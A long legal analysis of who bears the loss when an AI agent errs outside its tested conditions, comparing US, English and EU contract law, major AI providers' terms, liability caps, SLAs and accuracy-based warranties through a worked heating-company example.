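Mortenson had sued for breach of warranty, so the decision does not establish that the limit would have defeated a fraud claim. It also binds only courts applying Washington law. But if a court followed it in the heating example, a cap of one year's fees would limit the company's warranty claim to £60,000, even if the provider had an internal test showing that its agent handled calls badly.

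### The 2010 software principles

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, proposed a different rule for known faults in its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (2010). A supplier that receives payment for software would warrant that the software had no material hidden defects that the supplier knew about at the time of transfer. The contract could not exclude this warranty, but the supplier could avoid liability by disclosing the defect. A supplier that carelessly failed to find a defect would not breach this warranty. The principles have no legal force unless a court adopts them.

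Under this rule, Timberline's memo would have been central to the case, because Mortenson could have used it to prove that Timberline knew of the bug. Timberline would have replied that the bug was too obscure to be material.

Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, jointly asked the institute in 2009 to postpone approving the principles. They objected that the compulsory warranty departed from existing law and restricted the parties' freedom to set their own terms. Developers also commonly release software with many known bugs, and whether each one is "material" and "hidden" is open to dispute. The principles' drafters, the law professors Robert Hillman and Maureen O'Rourke, replied that the law already penalised deliberate concealment. The UCC comments partly support this reply by requiring even a non-merchant making a one-off sale to disclose known material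 defects that an inspection would not reveal.

The rule would clearly cover a provider that had measured a high failure rate on telephone calls and sold its agent for calls without telling buyers. It would be harder to apply to a provider that knew only from published research that agents can fail on unfamiliar input, because that is not knowledge of a defect in its own product. A provider that never tested its agent on calls would also lack that knowledge, so the rule could discourage testing unless buyers demanded test results or another rule made providers responsible for what they should have known.

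### The four ways out of the tested conditions

The heating company has its strongest case if the provider oversold the agent. A brochure offering it for "all fault reports, by any channel" describes the product, so the company need not prove that the provider knew its plans or that it relied on the provider's judgement. If that description forms part of the contract, a general disclaimer is unlikely to cancel it. The amount the company could recover is less certain, because a provider can promise that an agent will handle calls without promising that it will miss only 0.2% of urgent ones. On the earlier assumptions, the loss due to the new conditions is between £100,000 and £380,000, and any enforceable liability cap would still apply.

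Warranty law is designed around a single delivery of goods, which complicates the company's claim if an update made the agent worse. The provider could argue that the agent matched its description when first delivered. The company could answer that the provider itself made the later change, and that a subscription includes a promise of working software throughout its term. The provider's statements about the update may also help the company. Under the D.C. Code comments, an assurance given after the sale is a change to the contract and is binding without further payment. A release note stating that the new version "now supports telephone transcripts" might therefore add a warranty that the original contract lacked.

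The provider is harder to hold liable when the agent's surroundings change after delivery. If a manufacturer introduces new fault codes, the agent may still have been merchantable when it was delivered. The company could argue that new boilers appear regularly and that coping with them is part of the agent's ordinary purpose, but this argument depends on an implied warranty, which the contract has probably disclaimed. The company would have a much stronger claim if the provider had expressly promised to keep the agent up to date with new boilers.

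The company's claim is weakest in the original example, where it extended the use itself. The provider made no statement about oil boilers or calls, and the company did not rely on the provider's judgement. If the instructions limited the agent to typed reports about gas boilers, they would also support the provider's argument that the company caused its own loss. The company's remaining argument is that buyers customarily use such agents for both fuels and for calls, which would bring the use within the agent's ordinary purpose. That argument fails if the contract validly disclaims the implied warranty of merchantability.

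### Questions the courts have yet to answer

Courts have rarely had to apply these rules to AI agents. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic AI* (2026), a slide deck for training lawyers, lists the UCC among several laws that might govern agents and describes much of the field as unsettled. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part I* reports that plaintiffs are already suing over the use of agents, but finds much uncertainty about how courts will analyse liability.

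A defect may be harder to prove in an AI agent than in the software in *Mortenson*, where Timberline's lead programmer acknowledged that repeating four steps could reproduce the error. An agent's mistake may not recur on a rerun, so a buyer may have to prove its case from failure rates. The UCC requires a bulk delivery of farm produce to be of "fair average" quality, which allows for a reasonable share of poor items. A court could treat an agent's decisions similarly, but it would need evidence of how many errors the trade accepts. Published decisions may provide little of that evidence, because some AI providers' terms send disputes to private arbitration.

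## English and European contract law on fitness for purpose

If English law governs the heating company's contract, a court will look first at what the provider expressly promised and then at the terms the law adds, which depend on what the provider supplied. Goods must meet a certain standard however careful the seller was, whereas a business that supplies a service usually promises only to take reasonable care. Many disputes about AI agents will depend on this difference, because a carefully tested agent can still fail.

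### Results and effort

Under section 14 of the *Sale of Goods Act 1979*, a business that sells goods promises that they are of satisfactory quality, meaning that a reasonable person would regard them as satisfactory given their description, price and the other circumstances. Quality can include safety, durability and fitness for all the purposes for which sellers commonly supply such goods. The promise does not cover a problem the seller specifically pointed out before the sale, or one the buyer should have noticed when examining the goods.

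If the buyer makes a particular purpose known to the seller, expressly or by implication, there is a further promise that the goods are reasonably fit for that purpose, even if it is uncommon. As in American law, this promise does not arise if the buyer did not rely on the seller's skill or judgement. In English law, it also does not arise if such reliance was unreasonable.

Taking care is no defence to either claim. *Fitness for the buyer's peculiar purpose* (Hedley, 1996) gives the example of *Frost v Aylesbury Dairy Co* (1905), in which a dairy sold milk containing typhoid and the buyer's wife died. The dairy was liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. But the goods need only be *reasonably* fit, so an agent that makes occasional mistakes can meet the standard.

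For services, section 13 of the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 requires only reasonable care and skill, which is the negligence standard (Lim, 2022, *B2B Artificial Intelligence Transactions*). A provider could meet it by building and testing its agent as well as a competent developer would, even though the agent missed 40 emergencies.

The two duties require different evidence. The heating company can use its own records to prove that the agent gave poor results. To prove that the provider was careless, the company needs the provider's development and testing files, and probably an expert to say what a competent provider would have done.

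The duties also differ in how the buyer's own carelessness affects damages. Lim describes *Trebor Bassett v ADT* (2012), in which a fire destroyed a confectionery factory. ADT had designed the fire-suppression system without reasonable care, but the court put 75% of the blame on the factory's owner, which had no sprinklers and had not separated the popcorn area from the rest of the building. The same deduction would reduce a £380,000 claim by the heating company to £95,000. According to Lim, courts cannot reduce damages this way when a seller breaks the strict duty of fitness, though a buyer that knows of a defect and keeps using the goods may lose the right to rely on that duty.

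### Whether software counts as goods

In 1988 the computer company ICL agreed to supply St Albans council with a system for administering the community charge, a local tax on adults. The software counted 2,966 too many people as owing the charge, so the council set it too low and overpaid the county council. The trial judge awarded St Albans £1,314,846. In *St Albans City and District Council v ICL* (1996), the Court of Appeal agreed that ICL was liable but disallowed £484,000 that the council had since collected from residents.

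The court rejected ICL's argument that, because both sides knew the software was still under development, the council had accepted it "bugs and all". Knowing that a system is unfinished does not commit a customer to accepting software that cannot do what it should at that stage. By the same reasoning, calling an agent a "preview" would probably not excuse a failure at a task the provider had agreed it would perform.

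ICL lost because it had expressly promised a system that would meet the statutory requirements. One of the judges, Sir Iain Glidewell, also considered what terms the law would have implied without that promise. He thought a disk was goods and a faulty program would make the disk defective, just as wrong instructions make a car repair manual defective. He did not regard a program alone as goods. An ICL employee had brought the software on a disk and copied it onto the council's computer, so the council had probably received no goods and the 1979 Act did not apply.

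Sir Iain would nevertheless have implied a term under the common law, the rules judges develop through their decisions. The term would have required the program to be reasonably capable of achieving its intended purpose, unless the contract provided otherwise. The other two judges agreed, but the point was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind later courts.

A hosted AI agent resembles software supplied without a disk. *Supply of Software not Sale of Goods*, from the technology-law society SCL, reports that courts have continued to distinguish such software from software supplied on a disk, and that in 2018 the Court of Appeal held that downloaded software was not goods under rules protecting commercial agents. SCL's *CJEU confirms downloaded software with perpetual licence is sale of goods* (2021) reports that the EU's Court of Justice took the opposite view of the same rules.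 But that ruling concerned a perpetual licence, so it offers little help to a company with a yearly subscription.

Lim thinks a contract between businesses for an AI system is more likely to be for services. The customer often supplies data and helps test the system, so Lim considers a duty of care fairer than strict liability. This argument is weaker for the heating agent, which the company bought ready-made. Lim also mentions cases in which judges treated software as goods, but neither side had disputed the point.

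It is therefore unsettled whether hosted agents count as goods. The common-law term could make the provider responsible for results even if they do not, but it protects buyers less than section 14 does. It covers only a purpose that both parties intended, and the provider can exclude it more easily.

### A use with an undisclosed peculiarity

A seller can escape the strict duty if the goods failed because of something unusual about the buyer. The leading case is *James Slater and Hamish Slater (A Firm) and Others v Finning Ltd* (1996), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court.

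The owners of a fishing vessel, *Aquarius II*, had lengthened it and increased its engine's power from 750 to 850 horsepower. After the engine's main bearings failed in 1986, a dealer called Finning supplied a new camshaft, the part that opens and closes the valves. The manufacturer said this redesigned model would work in all earlier engines of the type. After about 50 hours' running, part of the camshaft was badly worn. Finning replaced it twice with the same model, but the trouble returned each time. The owners eventually installed a different engine and claimed about £662,500.

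The owners' old engine went to a vessel in South Africa, where it ran on voyages averaging 54 days without camshaft trouble. Hundreds of other engines had also run well with the same model of camshaft. The trial judge concluded that something outside the engine had set off damaging vibrations in *Aquarius II*. Nobody discovered what it was, but the judge thought this did not matter because the evidence had ruled out the camshafts. The owners lost their claim and had to pay Finning £82,826 for unpaid bills and interest.

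The House of Lords upheld this result. A seller does not break the promise of fitness if the goods fail because of an abnormal feature of the buyer's circumstances that the seller was not told about, whether or not the buyer knew of it. Hedley explains that the judges relied on *Griffiths v Peter Conway* (1939), in which a woman with unusually sensitive skin developed dermatitis from a tweed coat made to her order. She had not known about her sensitivity either, but she lost because the seller could not have used its judgement about a condition it did not know about.

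Hedley thinks the result in *Slater* was fair but hard to reconcile with the 1979 Act. The owners had relied on Finning to choose a camshaft for a particular vessel, and it did not work in that vessel. In Hedley's view, the judges in effect created a defence for sellers who could not have foreseen the problem. Hedley argues this defence should be hard to establish, because buyers pay partly for a seller's knowledge of the more common peculiarities. It is also unclear who should bear the loss when the goods and the buyer are both ordinary but prove incompatible.

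The provider of an agent that had passed its tests could use similar evidence. If the same version worked well for other heating companies with similar reports, a court might infer that the problem lay in this company's data or telephone system, even if no expert could find the fault. The evidence would be much weaker if the other companies used the agent only for typed reports about gas boilers.

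Telephone calls could fall into the gap that Hedley identified, because callers who ramble are not unusual and an agent built for typed reports is not obviously defective. The heating company might also have to help solve the problem. Pinsent Masons' *Anglo Group Plc v Winther Brown & Co Limited* describes a 2000 decision that the buyer of a standard software package had to co-operate with the supplier and accept reasonable solutions. If the provider offered a form for staff to fill in during calls, the company might have been expected to use it.

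### A promised result

A provider that makes an express promise can be liable even if it followed an agreed standard and passed every check. In *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017), Højgaard designed and installed the foundations of two offshore wind farms for the energy company E.ON. The contract required Højgaard to follow an international design standard called J101. A technical document in the contract also stated that the design would ensure a lifetime of 20 years.

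One value in an equation in J101 was wrong by a factor of about ten, so the equation greatly overstated the strength of the joints in the foundations. Højgaard used the equation, and the organisation that published J101 certified the design. Højgaard finished the work in February 2009, and the joints began to fail in April 2010. The repairs cost €26.25 million.

The trial judge found that Højgaard had not been negligent but had broken its promise. The Court of Appeal reversed, calling the 20-year clause "too slender a thread" to support so heavy an obligation. The Supreme Court restored Højgaard's liability because the contract described its technical requirements as minimums, so complying with J101 did not excuse Højgaard from meeting the more demanding 20-year requirement. The court added that British and Canadian judges generally enforce a promised result even if the customer specified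 or approved the design, because the contractor takes the risk when it agrees to a design that cannot achieve what it promised.

An agent's test plays a similar role to J101. If the provider promised that its agent would identify urgent reports from any channel, it could not avoid liability by showing that the agent had passed a respected benchmark, even one the heating company had chosen. A sentence in a technical annex could create that obligation. The *Slater* defence would also be weaker against an express promise like the one E.ON sued on, because the owners of *Aquarius II* relied on a term implied by law.

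A promise to achieve a result can allow for some risk of failure. J101 set a target annual probability of failure of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and Lord Neuberger, who gave the judgment, would have interpreted the 20-year promise as allowing for that risk. A court could likewise interpret a promise about an AI agent as allowing for a stated error rate.

### When exclusions fail

A disclaimer that works in the United States may fail in England. In *Tullow Ghana Limited v Vallourec Oil and Gas France S.A.S* (2025), an oil company claimed more than $257 million over leaking well tubing that had cost about $4.8 million. The supplier relied on a clause disclaiming all other warranties, including merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose. The High Court held that the clause was not part of the contract and would not have protected the supplier even if it had been. The clause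 did not mention "conditions", which are what Section 14 creates and which English law treats as more important promises than warranties. A clause making the written contract the entire agreement did not exclude them either.

A provider that used an American disclaimer in an English contract could have the same problem if its agent counted as goods. If the agent did not count as goods, a court might find that even a loosely worded disclaimer displaced the common-law term.

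Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a clear exclusion in a business's standard terms must also be reasonable. The business relying on it has to prove this, and the court judges reasonableness by the circumstances when the parties made the contract. Lim lists factors including bargaining power, the customer's knowledge of the term and the availability of insurance. No clause can exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence.

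ICL's standard terms limited its liability to £100,000. The trial judge in *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1994) found the cap unreasonable because ICL had not tried to justify the figure, for example by the cost of insurance. The Court of Appeal agreed. It also rejected ICL's argument that negotiations had taken the contract outside the Act, because the standard terms were effectively unchanged.

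A cap that two businesses have negotiated on equal terms is harder to challenge. SCL's *SAM v Hedley's* (2003) describes how *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001) changed the law on computer contracts. In *Watford*, the Court of Appeal upheld the supplier's exclusions and warned judges to be cautious about interfering when parties of equal bargaining power have agreed who bears a risk. The heating company would have a better argument if the provider had refused to negotiate its £60,000 cap. Lim adds that a provider's much greater expertise in machine learning may make an exclusion unreasonable.

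A foreign provider may avoid this test. The 1977 Act's main controls do not apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it, as could happen with a Californian company.

### Consumer contracts

The Consumer Rights Act 2015 protects individuals who buy mainly for private purposes. Digital content they pay for must be of satisfactory quality, match its description and be fit for any particular purpose they made known to the trader, who cannot exclude these terms. Lim points out that the Act treats downloads and disks alike, but that Parliament did not add digital content to the Sale of Goods Act 1979, which suggests that software alone is still not goods in business sales. The 2015 Act might protect a householder who bought an agent to run their heating, but the heating company could not use it against the agent's provider. The company must itself use reasonable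 care and skill when it services household customers' boilers, and it cannot exclude that duty.

The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019/770) has applied since January 2022, after Britain left the EU. It covers digital services, including hosted software, so a consumer does not have to show that an agent counts as goods. The agent must match the contract and also meet an objective standard. That standard requires it to be fit for the normal uses of such services and to perform as a consumer can reasonably expect, given advertising and other public statements.

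A trader can depart from the objective standard only if it specifically tells the consumer which characteristic falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. Stating in the general terms that the agent was tested only in English would not be enough.

The trader must also supply the updates needed to keep the service up to standard, including security updates. For a subscription, this duty lasts as long as the contract. If new boilers used unfamiliar fault codes, a consumer could argue that an agent sold to diagnose boiler faults needed an update to recognise them. Section 14 of the 1979 Act is less helpful here because, like American warranty law, it mainly covers the condition of goods on delivery.

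The directive protects only consumers, although EU countries may give small businesses similar rights. It also requires countries to let a trader that is liable to a consumer claim against whoever earlier in the supply chain caused the problem. Each country's own contract law governs other disputes between businesses.

### The oil boilers, disclosed and undisclosed

Suppose the heating company's 1,000 untested reports consisted of 600 written reports about oil boilers, with 25 misses, and 400 telephone calls about gas boilers, with 15. Suppose also that a reasonably fit agent would have missed 1% of each group. It would have missed 6 of the oil reports, so the other 19 misses represent a loss of £190,000. The same calculation gives £110,000 for the calls.

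The table shows how much of the £190,000 the company might recover, before any liability cap. Where the provider's duty is to take reasonable care, the table assumes that the company was half to blame because it never checked the agent's decisions.

| Before the sale | Provider must supply a fit agent | Provider must take reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| The company said it serviced oil boilers and relied on the provider's advice | £190,000 | £95,000 if the provider neither tested the agent on oil boilers nor gave a warning |
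| The company said nothing, but most of the provider's customers serviced both fuels | Probably £190,000 | £95,000 if a competent provider would have tested both |
| The company said nothing, and few customers serviced oil boilers | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

Telling the provider what it needed the agent for would not help the company if the provider had replied that it had tested the agent only on gas boilers and could not recommend it for oil, because the company could then no longer reasonably rely on the provider's judgement. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would protect the provider much less, since Lim argues that a provider must be more precise than that to escape the duty of satisfactory quality.

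If the company kept quiet, the provider would not have known that the company serviced oil boilers. The provider would then have a better defence than Finning, which knew which vessel the camshaft was for. But the defence works only if the use is unusual, and servicing oil boilers may not be unusual for a heating company.

If the company had told the provider only about oil boilers, it would still bear the £110,000 loss from the calls, unless customers commonly used such agents for calls.

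Sellers of goods are strictly liable for fitness, a buyer must make any special purpose known, and courts enforce a clear promise of a result. These rules are settled, but applying them to a hosted agent is an inference. *You're Only Liable Twice*, from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, discusses whether an unexpected output breaches the contract if the agent otherwise operates perfectly, and concludes that the answer depends on the contract or remains open in English law.

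If the £60,000 cap is reasonable, it makes no difference whether the company's claim is worth £190,000 or £95,000.

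## Provider terms and service level agreements in use

Published terms for AI products usually cap the provider's liability at one year's fees, like the £60,000 cap in the heating example. The large providers also do not promise accurate results, and they make the customer responsible for what an agent does. A business can try to negotiate better terms, but an ordinary service level agreement would not help it much because it covers how often the software is running and not wrong decisions.

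### Terms of the large providers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell general models as well as agents. A company that builds its own agent on one of these models, as the heating agent's provider may have done, accepts the seller's terms, and those terms affect what it can safely promise its own buyers.

The current version of OpenAI's main business contract, the Services Agreement, took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' online terms, quotes clauses on updates and excluded damages from that version, and they match the agreement OpenAI published in May 2025. The table below takes its OpenAI warranty and indemnity wording from the May 2025 agreement. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular products, including agents. The other two columns draw on Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google Cloud's service-specific terms. Google's general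 cap and notice period come from ConductAtlas.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of version | May 2025 and January 2026 (agreement); 13 November 2026 (service terms) | 17 June 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Warranty and disclaimer | The service will match its documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" | No warranty of performance; "as is" | Output may be inaccurate, and the services are not designed to meet the customer's legal or other obligations |
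| Use restrictions | Not intended for diagnosis or treatment; customers must follow the documentation when building on its models | Usage policy applies; no competing products | No clinical use; no services aimed at under-18s |
| Customer's responsibility | The agent's actions, and oversight suited to the task | Deciding whether output suits the use and whether a person should review it | Changing safety filters or disregarding safety instructions |
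| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Main exceptions to it | Modified output; use with other companies' products; ignored safety features | Modified output; use with other companies' technology; the customer's own data | Modified output; disabled or ignored filters; output the customer should have known was infringing |
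| Cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities | 12 months' fees; for previews, $25,000 if that is lower |
| Notice of changes | If an update materially reduces what the service can do | 30 days for new terms; no clause on new models | 12 months for interface changes that break customers' software |

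Microsoft's terms are similar, according to Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*. They make users responsible for how they use the output of its Copilot assistant, and they do not guarantee that the output is accurate or suitable for making decisions.

OpenAI gives the only warranty in the table about how a product performs. It covers whether the product matches its documentation, and it applies only if the customer keeps to the agreement. The documentation is therefore the nearest thing in these terms to a statement of tested conditions. If the heating agent came with the same warranty and its documentation described only how it sorts typed reports, the company could claim if the agent was unable to sort them. Missing urgent reports among the call transcripts would not breach the warranty, because the documentation doesn't cover transcripts. Even for typed reports,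 documentation that lists features without error rates gives a buyer little to measure the agent against.

Customers get even less protection for products still in preview. OpenAI accepts no liability for them, and Google Cloud gives no uptime commitment or indemnity. A customer that builds an important process on a newly released agent should check whether the provider labels it a preview.

The indemnities cover claims that the AI's output or training infringed someone's intellectual property, so none of them would pay for a missed emergency. Even for intellectual property claims, the exceptions may matter more with agents than with chatbots, because an agent works through other companies' software, and OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude claims that arise from combining their products with such software.

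OpenAI's customers must also indemnify it if a third party sues it over an application they built, and the cap does not apply. If the heating agent runs on an OpenAI model and the injured householder sues OpenAI, the agent's provider would have to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages. The provider therefore has a strong reason to seek a matching indemnity from the heating company.

### Responsibility for an agent's actions

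The newest clauses deal with agents directly. OpenAI's November 2026 terms let the customer decide what access, authority and instructions to give its agents, and make the customer responsible for what they do. The customer must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", review the agent's actions and watch for mistaken payments. Google's 30 March 2026 terms for the Business Edition of *Gemini Enterprise*, a finished product that includes agents, make the customer solely responsible for configuring and supervising the agents and "for all actions they perform".

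Breaching a duty of oversight can defeat a claim as well as affect who is blamed. When missing a report could leave carbon monoxide in someone's home, appropriate oversight probably includes having a person check a sample of the reports the agent marked as routine. If the heating company checked none, the provider could answer any claim by pointing to the company's own breach.

Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI* questions how far such clauses will work. The law firm thinks they still make sense for an agent that regularly hands its work back to a person. It is unclear how courts would treat them when an agent works without those checkpoints, partly because judges are reluctant to interpret a contract in a way that makes a party's main obligation almost meaningless. A provider is also in an awkward position if it markets an agent as needing no human checks but requires them in its terms.

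*Agentic AI: The liability gap your contracts may not cover* (Clifford Chance, 2026) warns that the customer may bear the whole loss even if it configured the agent correctly. Standard technology contracts exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, which a faulty agent is most likely to cause, for example by mispricing a product or deleting a database. Many contracts also give the customer no right to see the agent's logs, stop it in real time or get the supplier's help with an investigation.

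Sellers of ordinary business software are writing AI terms too. Linear's *Terms of Service Changes* (2026) announced an addendum for AI services, which applied to existing customers of its project-planning software from 11 July. Linear also promised to defend customers against intellectual property claims and extended its liability caps, which had previously limited only its own liability, to cover customers' liability as well.

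### How common these terms are

Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 16,140 signed agreements from 2,223 companies, including confidentiality agreements and software subscription contracts. Among the subscription contracts, 96% capped liability at one times the fees. Only 6.9% set a higher cap, usually called a supercap, for particular claims, while 10.2% left some claims uncapped, up from 1.1% a year earlier. The uncapped claims tended to involve extreme conduct such as fraud and gross negligence.

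One subscription contract in five now includes a negotiated change to the standard AI terms, compared with fewer than one in 25 in 2024. Not all of these changes protect customers against errors. Many concern the provider's use of customer data to train models, which 14% of the contracts prohibit. Others favour the provider, for example by making the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of the output. All the contracts began as Common Paper templates, so the percentages may not hold for contracts that a large provider drafts itself.

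Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses data from the contract-rating company TermScout to compare AI contracts with software subscription contracts in general. The website State of AI dates the figures to March 2025.

| Term | AI contracts | Software subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Seller caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
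| Seller warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Seller promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

The widest gap is in the documentation warranty, the only promise OpenAI makes about performance. Mack does not state how many AI contracts were in the sample, so the exact percentages may be unreliable, but their direction is consistent with the published terms.

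### Uptime and service credits

A service level agreement (SLA) sets a target for a service, the period over which to measure it, and a remedy if the provider misses the target. The target is typically for uptime (the share of time the service is available) or response time. The usual remedy is a service credit, which returns a percentage of the fee for the affected period. Common Paper found SLAs in 26% of subscription contracts.

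Suppose the heating agent's provider promises 99.9% monthly uptime. It credits 10% of the month's fee if uptime is below 99.9%, and 25% if it is below 99%. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the agent can be down for 43 minutes before the provider owes a credit. An eight-hour outage would reduce uptime to 98.9%, and the company would receive a credit of 25% of its £5,000 monthly fee, or £1,250. If the SLA measured uptime over a year, the same outage would reduce uptime only to 99.91%, and the company would receive nothing.

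Contracts often make the credit an exclusive remedy, so the customer can claim nothing else for the missed target. If the company lost £10,000 because an emergency went unnoticed during those eight hours, it would still receive only £1,250. A clause that makes the credit the only remedy for "any failure of the service", rather than just for "unavailability", might also block a claim for losses caused by wrong decisions.

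None of the 40 misses would have earned the company a credit. An agent can respond within a second, every day of the year, and still put urgent reports in the wrong queue. In a month with four misses and no downtime, the company would lose £40,000 even though the provider met its SLA. An outage may do less harm than misrouted reports, because staff notice it and start sorting reports by hand.

### Measuring what the agent does

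Bristows suggest that customers negotiate measures of the agent's expected behaviour and base a warranty or payment on them. They also recommend a trial against agreed criteria before full deployment. The heating company could have run its own call transcripts through the agent for a month and found the problem before relying on it.

The most direct measure is accuracy on an agreed set of test cases, and a larger set better protects both parties from chance results. Suppose the contract allows the agent to miss 1% of reports. On a set of 100, that permits one miss. An agent with a true miss rate of 4% would pass about 9% of the time by luck, and a good agent with a true rate of 0.5% would fail about as often. On a set of 500, with five misses allowed, the bad agent would almost never pass and the good one would fail about 4% of the time.

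The parties must also agree what to count. If 200 of the heating company's 1,000 untested reports were urgent, an agent that missed 40 of those 200 would have missed 4% of all reports but 20% of emergencies. The second figure is closer to what the company cares about. The test set must include telephone calls and oil boilers if the company plans to use the agent for them. It also needs new cases periodically, because a provider that has seen the set could tune the agent to pass it.

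Provider terms can also restrict who runs the test. Google Cloud allows customers to run benchmark tests of its services but does not allow them to let a third party do so. A heating company with no technical staff would need Google's permission to bring in an outside tester.

Another measure is the escalation rate, the share of cases that the agent passes to a person. It should be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that escalated every report would miss nothing but save no work, and an agent required to escalate less would guess more often. A contract could require the agent to miss no more than 1% of reports and escalate no more than 15%.

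Passing a test once is not enough if the provider later changes the model. OpenAI promises notice only of an update that materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice if it does. An update that improved average performance but made the agent worse at one make of boiler would probably not require notice. Experiments have found this kind of "negative flip". Google's twelve months' notice of interface changes does not solve this either, because a model's decisions can change while the interface stays the same.

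A stronger clause would require the provider to announce every model change, repeat the agreed test on the new version, and keep the old one running until the new one passes. A provider that rents its model from another company can promise this only if that company keeps old versions available.

Payment by outcome gives the provider a direct interest in how well the agent works. Bristows mention gainshare, in which the supplier's pay depends on the benefit to the customer. In their example of a customer-service agent, the measures could include customer satisfaction and stock management. These can change for many reasons unrelated to the agent, so the parties may argue about who deserves the credit. The provider also risks only its fee. If the heating agent's provider earned nothing for the year, the company would save £60,000 in fees against a loss of £400,000.

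### Clauses for use outside the tested conditions

Parties can write the tested conditions into the contract as its scope, and the provider can warrant a miss rate only within that scope. Adding telephone calls to the heating agent's scope would then require a new test and a written amendment. Such a clause makes the provider's promise clearer, but it also makes it easier for the provider to refuse a claim.

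Technical blocks can enforce part of the agreed scope of use. But if the software accepts an input outside that scope, such as call transcripts, the company using it may argue that the provider allowed the use. The contract should therefore state whether accepting an input means approving its use.

Because an agent's surroundings can change, the agreement needs to require both parties to report drift, meaning gradual movement away from the tested conditions. The provider of a hosted agent may be able to detect unfamiliar fault codes across many customers, while the heating company is the first to learn that an engineer should have gone out sooner. A useful clause would specify what each must report. For example, the provider might have to warn the company when more than 5% of a month's reports contained codes absent from the test, and the company might have to tell the provider about every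 missed emergency within a week.

A provider may want its warranty to lapse when the customer goes outside the scope, and it is worth negotiating how much of the warranty lapses. If a single call transcript cancelled all of it, the heating company would also lose its protection for typed reports about gas boilers. A fairer version excludes only the out-of-scope reports. The parties would still need to agree who must prove whether a report was in scope, though dated logs of each decision would usually be enough proof.

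Indemnities can have similar limits. The Malaysian law firm HHQ proposes that the supplier indemnify the deployer when an agent acts outside its instructions. It thinks suppliers would resist a wider promise, since the agent's behaviour often depends on instructions that the deployer wrote. This indemnity would help if a customer-service agent issued refunds it had no authority to give. But an agent can follow its instructions exactly and still be outside its tested conditions. The heating company's agent sorted the reports as instructed, but did it badly, so the indemnity would not help the company.

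Finally, the contract can set separate liability caps for different claims. Common Paper's standard agreement by default gives a higher cap to claims about confidentiality, privacy and security, and indemnities. A company that wants a higher cap for wrong decisions has to add them. The provider might accept a cap of five times the fees for errors within the scope and keep the ordinary cap for everything else.

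### Why providers refuse, and what buyers reply

Providers argue that AI output is probabilistic, so nobody can guarantee that a particular answer will be right. They add that the customer chooses the task, the data and the permissions. Jason Barnwell, chief legal officer of the contract-software company Agiloft, told Barry that businesses have accepted terms with the same basic structure from conventional software suppliers for decades.

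A provider could raise its fee to cover the £20,000 that misses would cost at the tested rate, but no heating company would pay a fee high enough to cover £400,000. Clifford Chance acknowledge that customers often accept a less fair split of liability in return for a cheaper product.

The argument from probability justifies not promising that every answer will be right, but it doesn't justify promising nothing, because a provider that has measured a miss rate can warrant one, with some allowance for chance. Barry thinks the argument has some force for a consumer chatbot but much less when a provider sells the same model at a premium for important business decisions. Mark Khater of the University of Cambridge, whom Barry interviewed, adds that disclaimers suited software whose operator controlled the output, which is not the case for an agent acting without step-by-step review.

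The provider's argument about control is stronger where the customer has extended the agent's use, as the heating company did, and weaker where the provider changed the model or knew of a fault. Khater recommends negotiating an accuracy warranty for the specific use, a partial indemnity for serious errors in high-stakes work, and a duty to disclose known problems. Such a disclosure duty would especially help the heating company if the provider had already seen the agent mishandle calls elsewhere.

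Barry considers large financial institutions powerful enough to demand all three, though most do not. JPMorgan Chase, one such institution, publicly set requirements for its AI suppliers in a one-page letter dated 24 February, *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws* (2026). The bank tells suppliers that their systems must meet key legal requirements that it relies on for its own compliance. It asks for systems that do not pass themselves off as human and that can label AI-generated content, keep records and support human oversight. It also asks for CE marking, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules.

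The letter does not cover who pays for an agent's mistakes or the conditions in which a supplier tested it. Some of its requirements would still help in a dispute. Records could show what input the agent received, and oversight features would let staff intervene before a mistake became expensive. JPMorgan may have negotiated caps and warranties in its individual contracts. A small heating company could copy the letter, but a supplier would have much less reason to comply.

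### The heating company's recovery

Suppose the company proves that a breach of contract caused the whole £400,000 loss. The table shows the most it could recover under different terms.

| Contract terms | Company recovers at most | Company bears |
|---|---|---|
| Service credits for downtime as the only remedy for any failure | £0 | £400,000 |
| Cap of twelve months' fees | £60,000 | £340,000 |
| Cap of twice the annual fees | £120,000 | £280,000 |
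| Cap of five times the annual fees | £300,000 | £100,000 |
| No cap, with a warranty that the agent will miss no more than 1% | £300,000 | £100,000 |

In the last row, the warranty allows 10 misses in 1,000 reports, so the company recovers the cost of the other 30. This assumes that the warranty covers calls and oil boilers. If it covers only typed reports about gas boilers, the company recovers nothing.

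The usual cap may be worth less than £60,000. OpenAI's limit is the amount paid in the twelve months before the event that gave rise to the liability. A customer that paid £5,000 a month and suffered its loss after three months could recover only £15,000. The limit covers total liability under the agreement, so 40 misses would share one cap. Anthropic's terms also exclude lost revenue, lost goodwill and all consequential losses before the cap applies. Under a similar clause, much of the £400,000 might not be recoverable.

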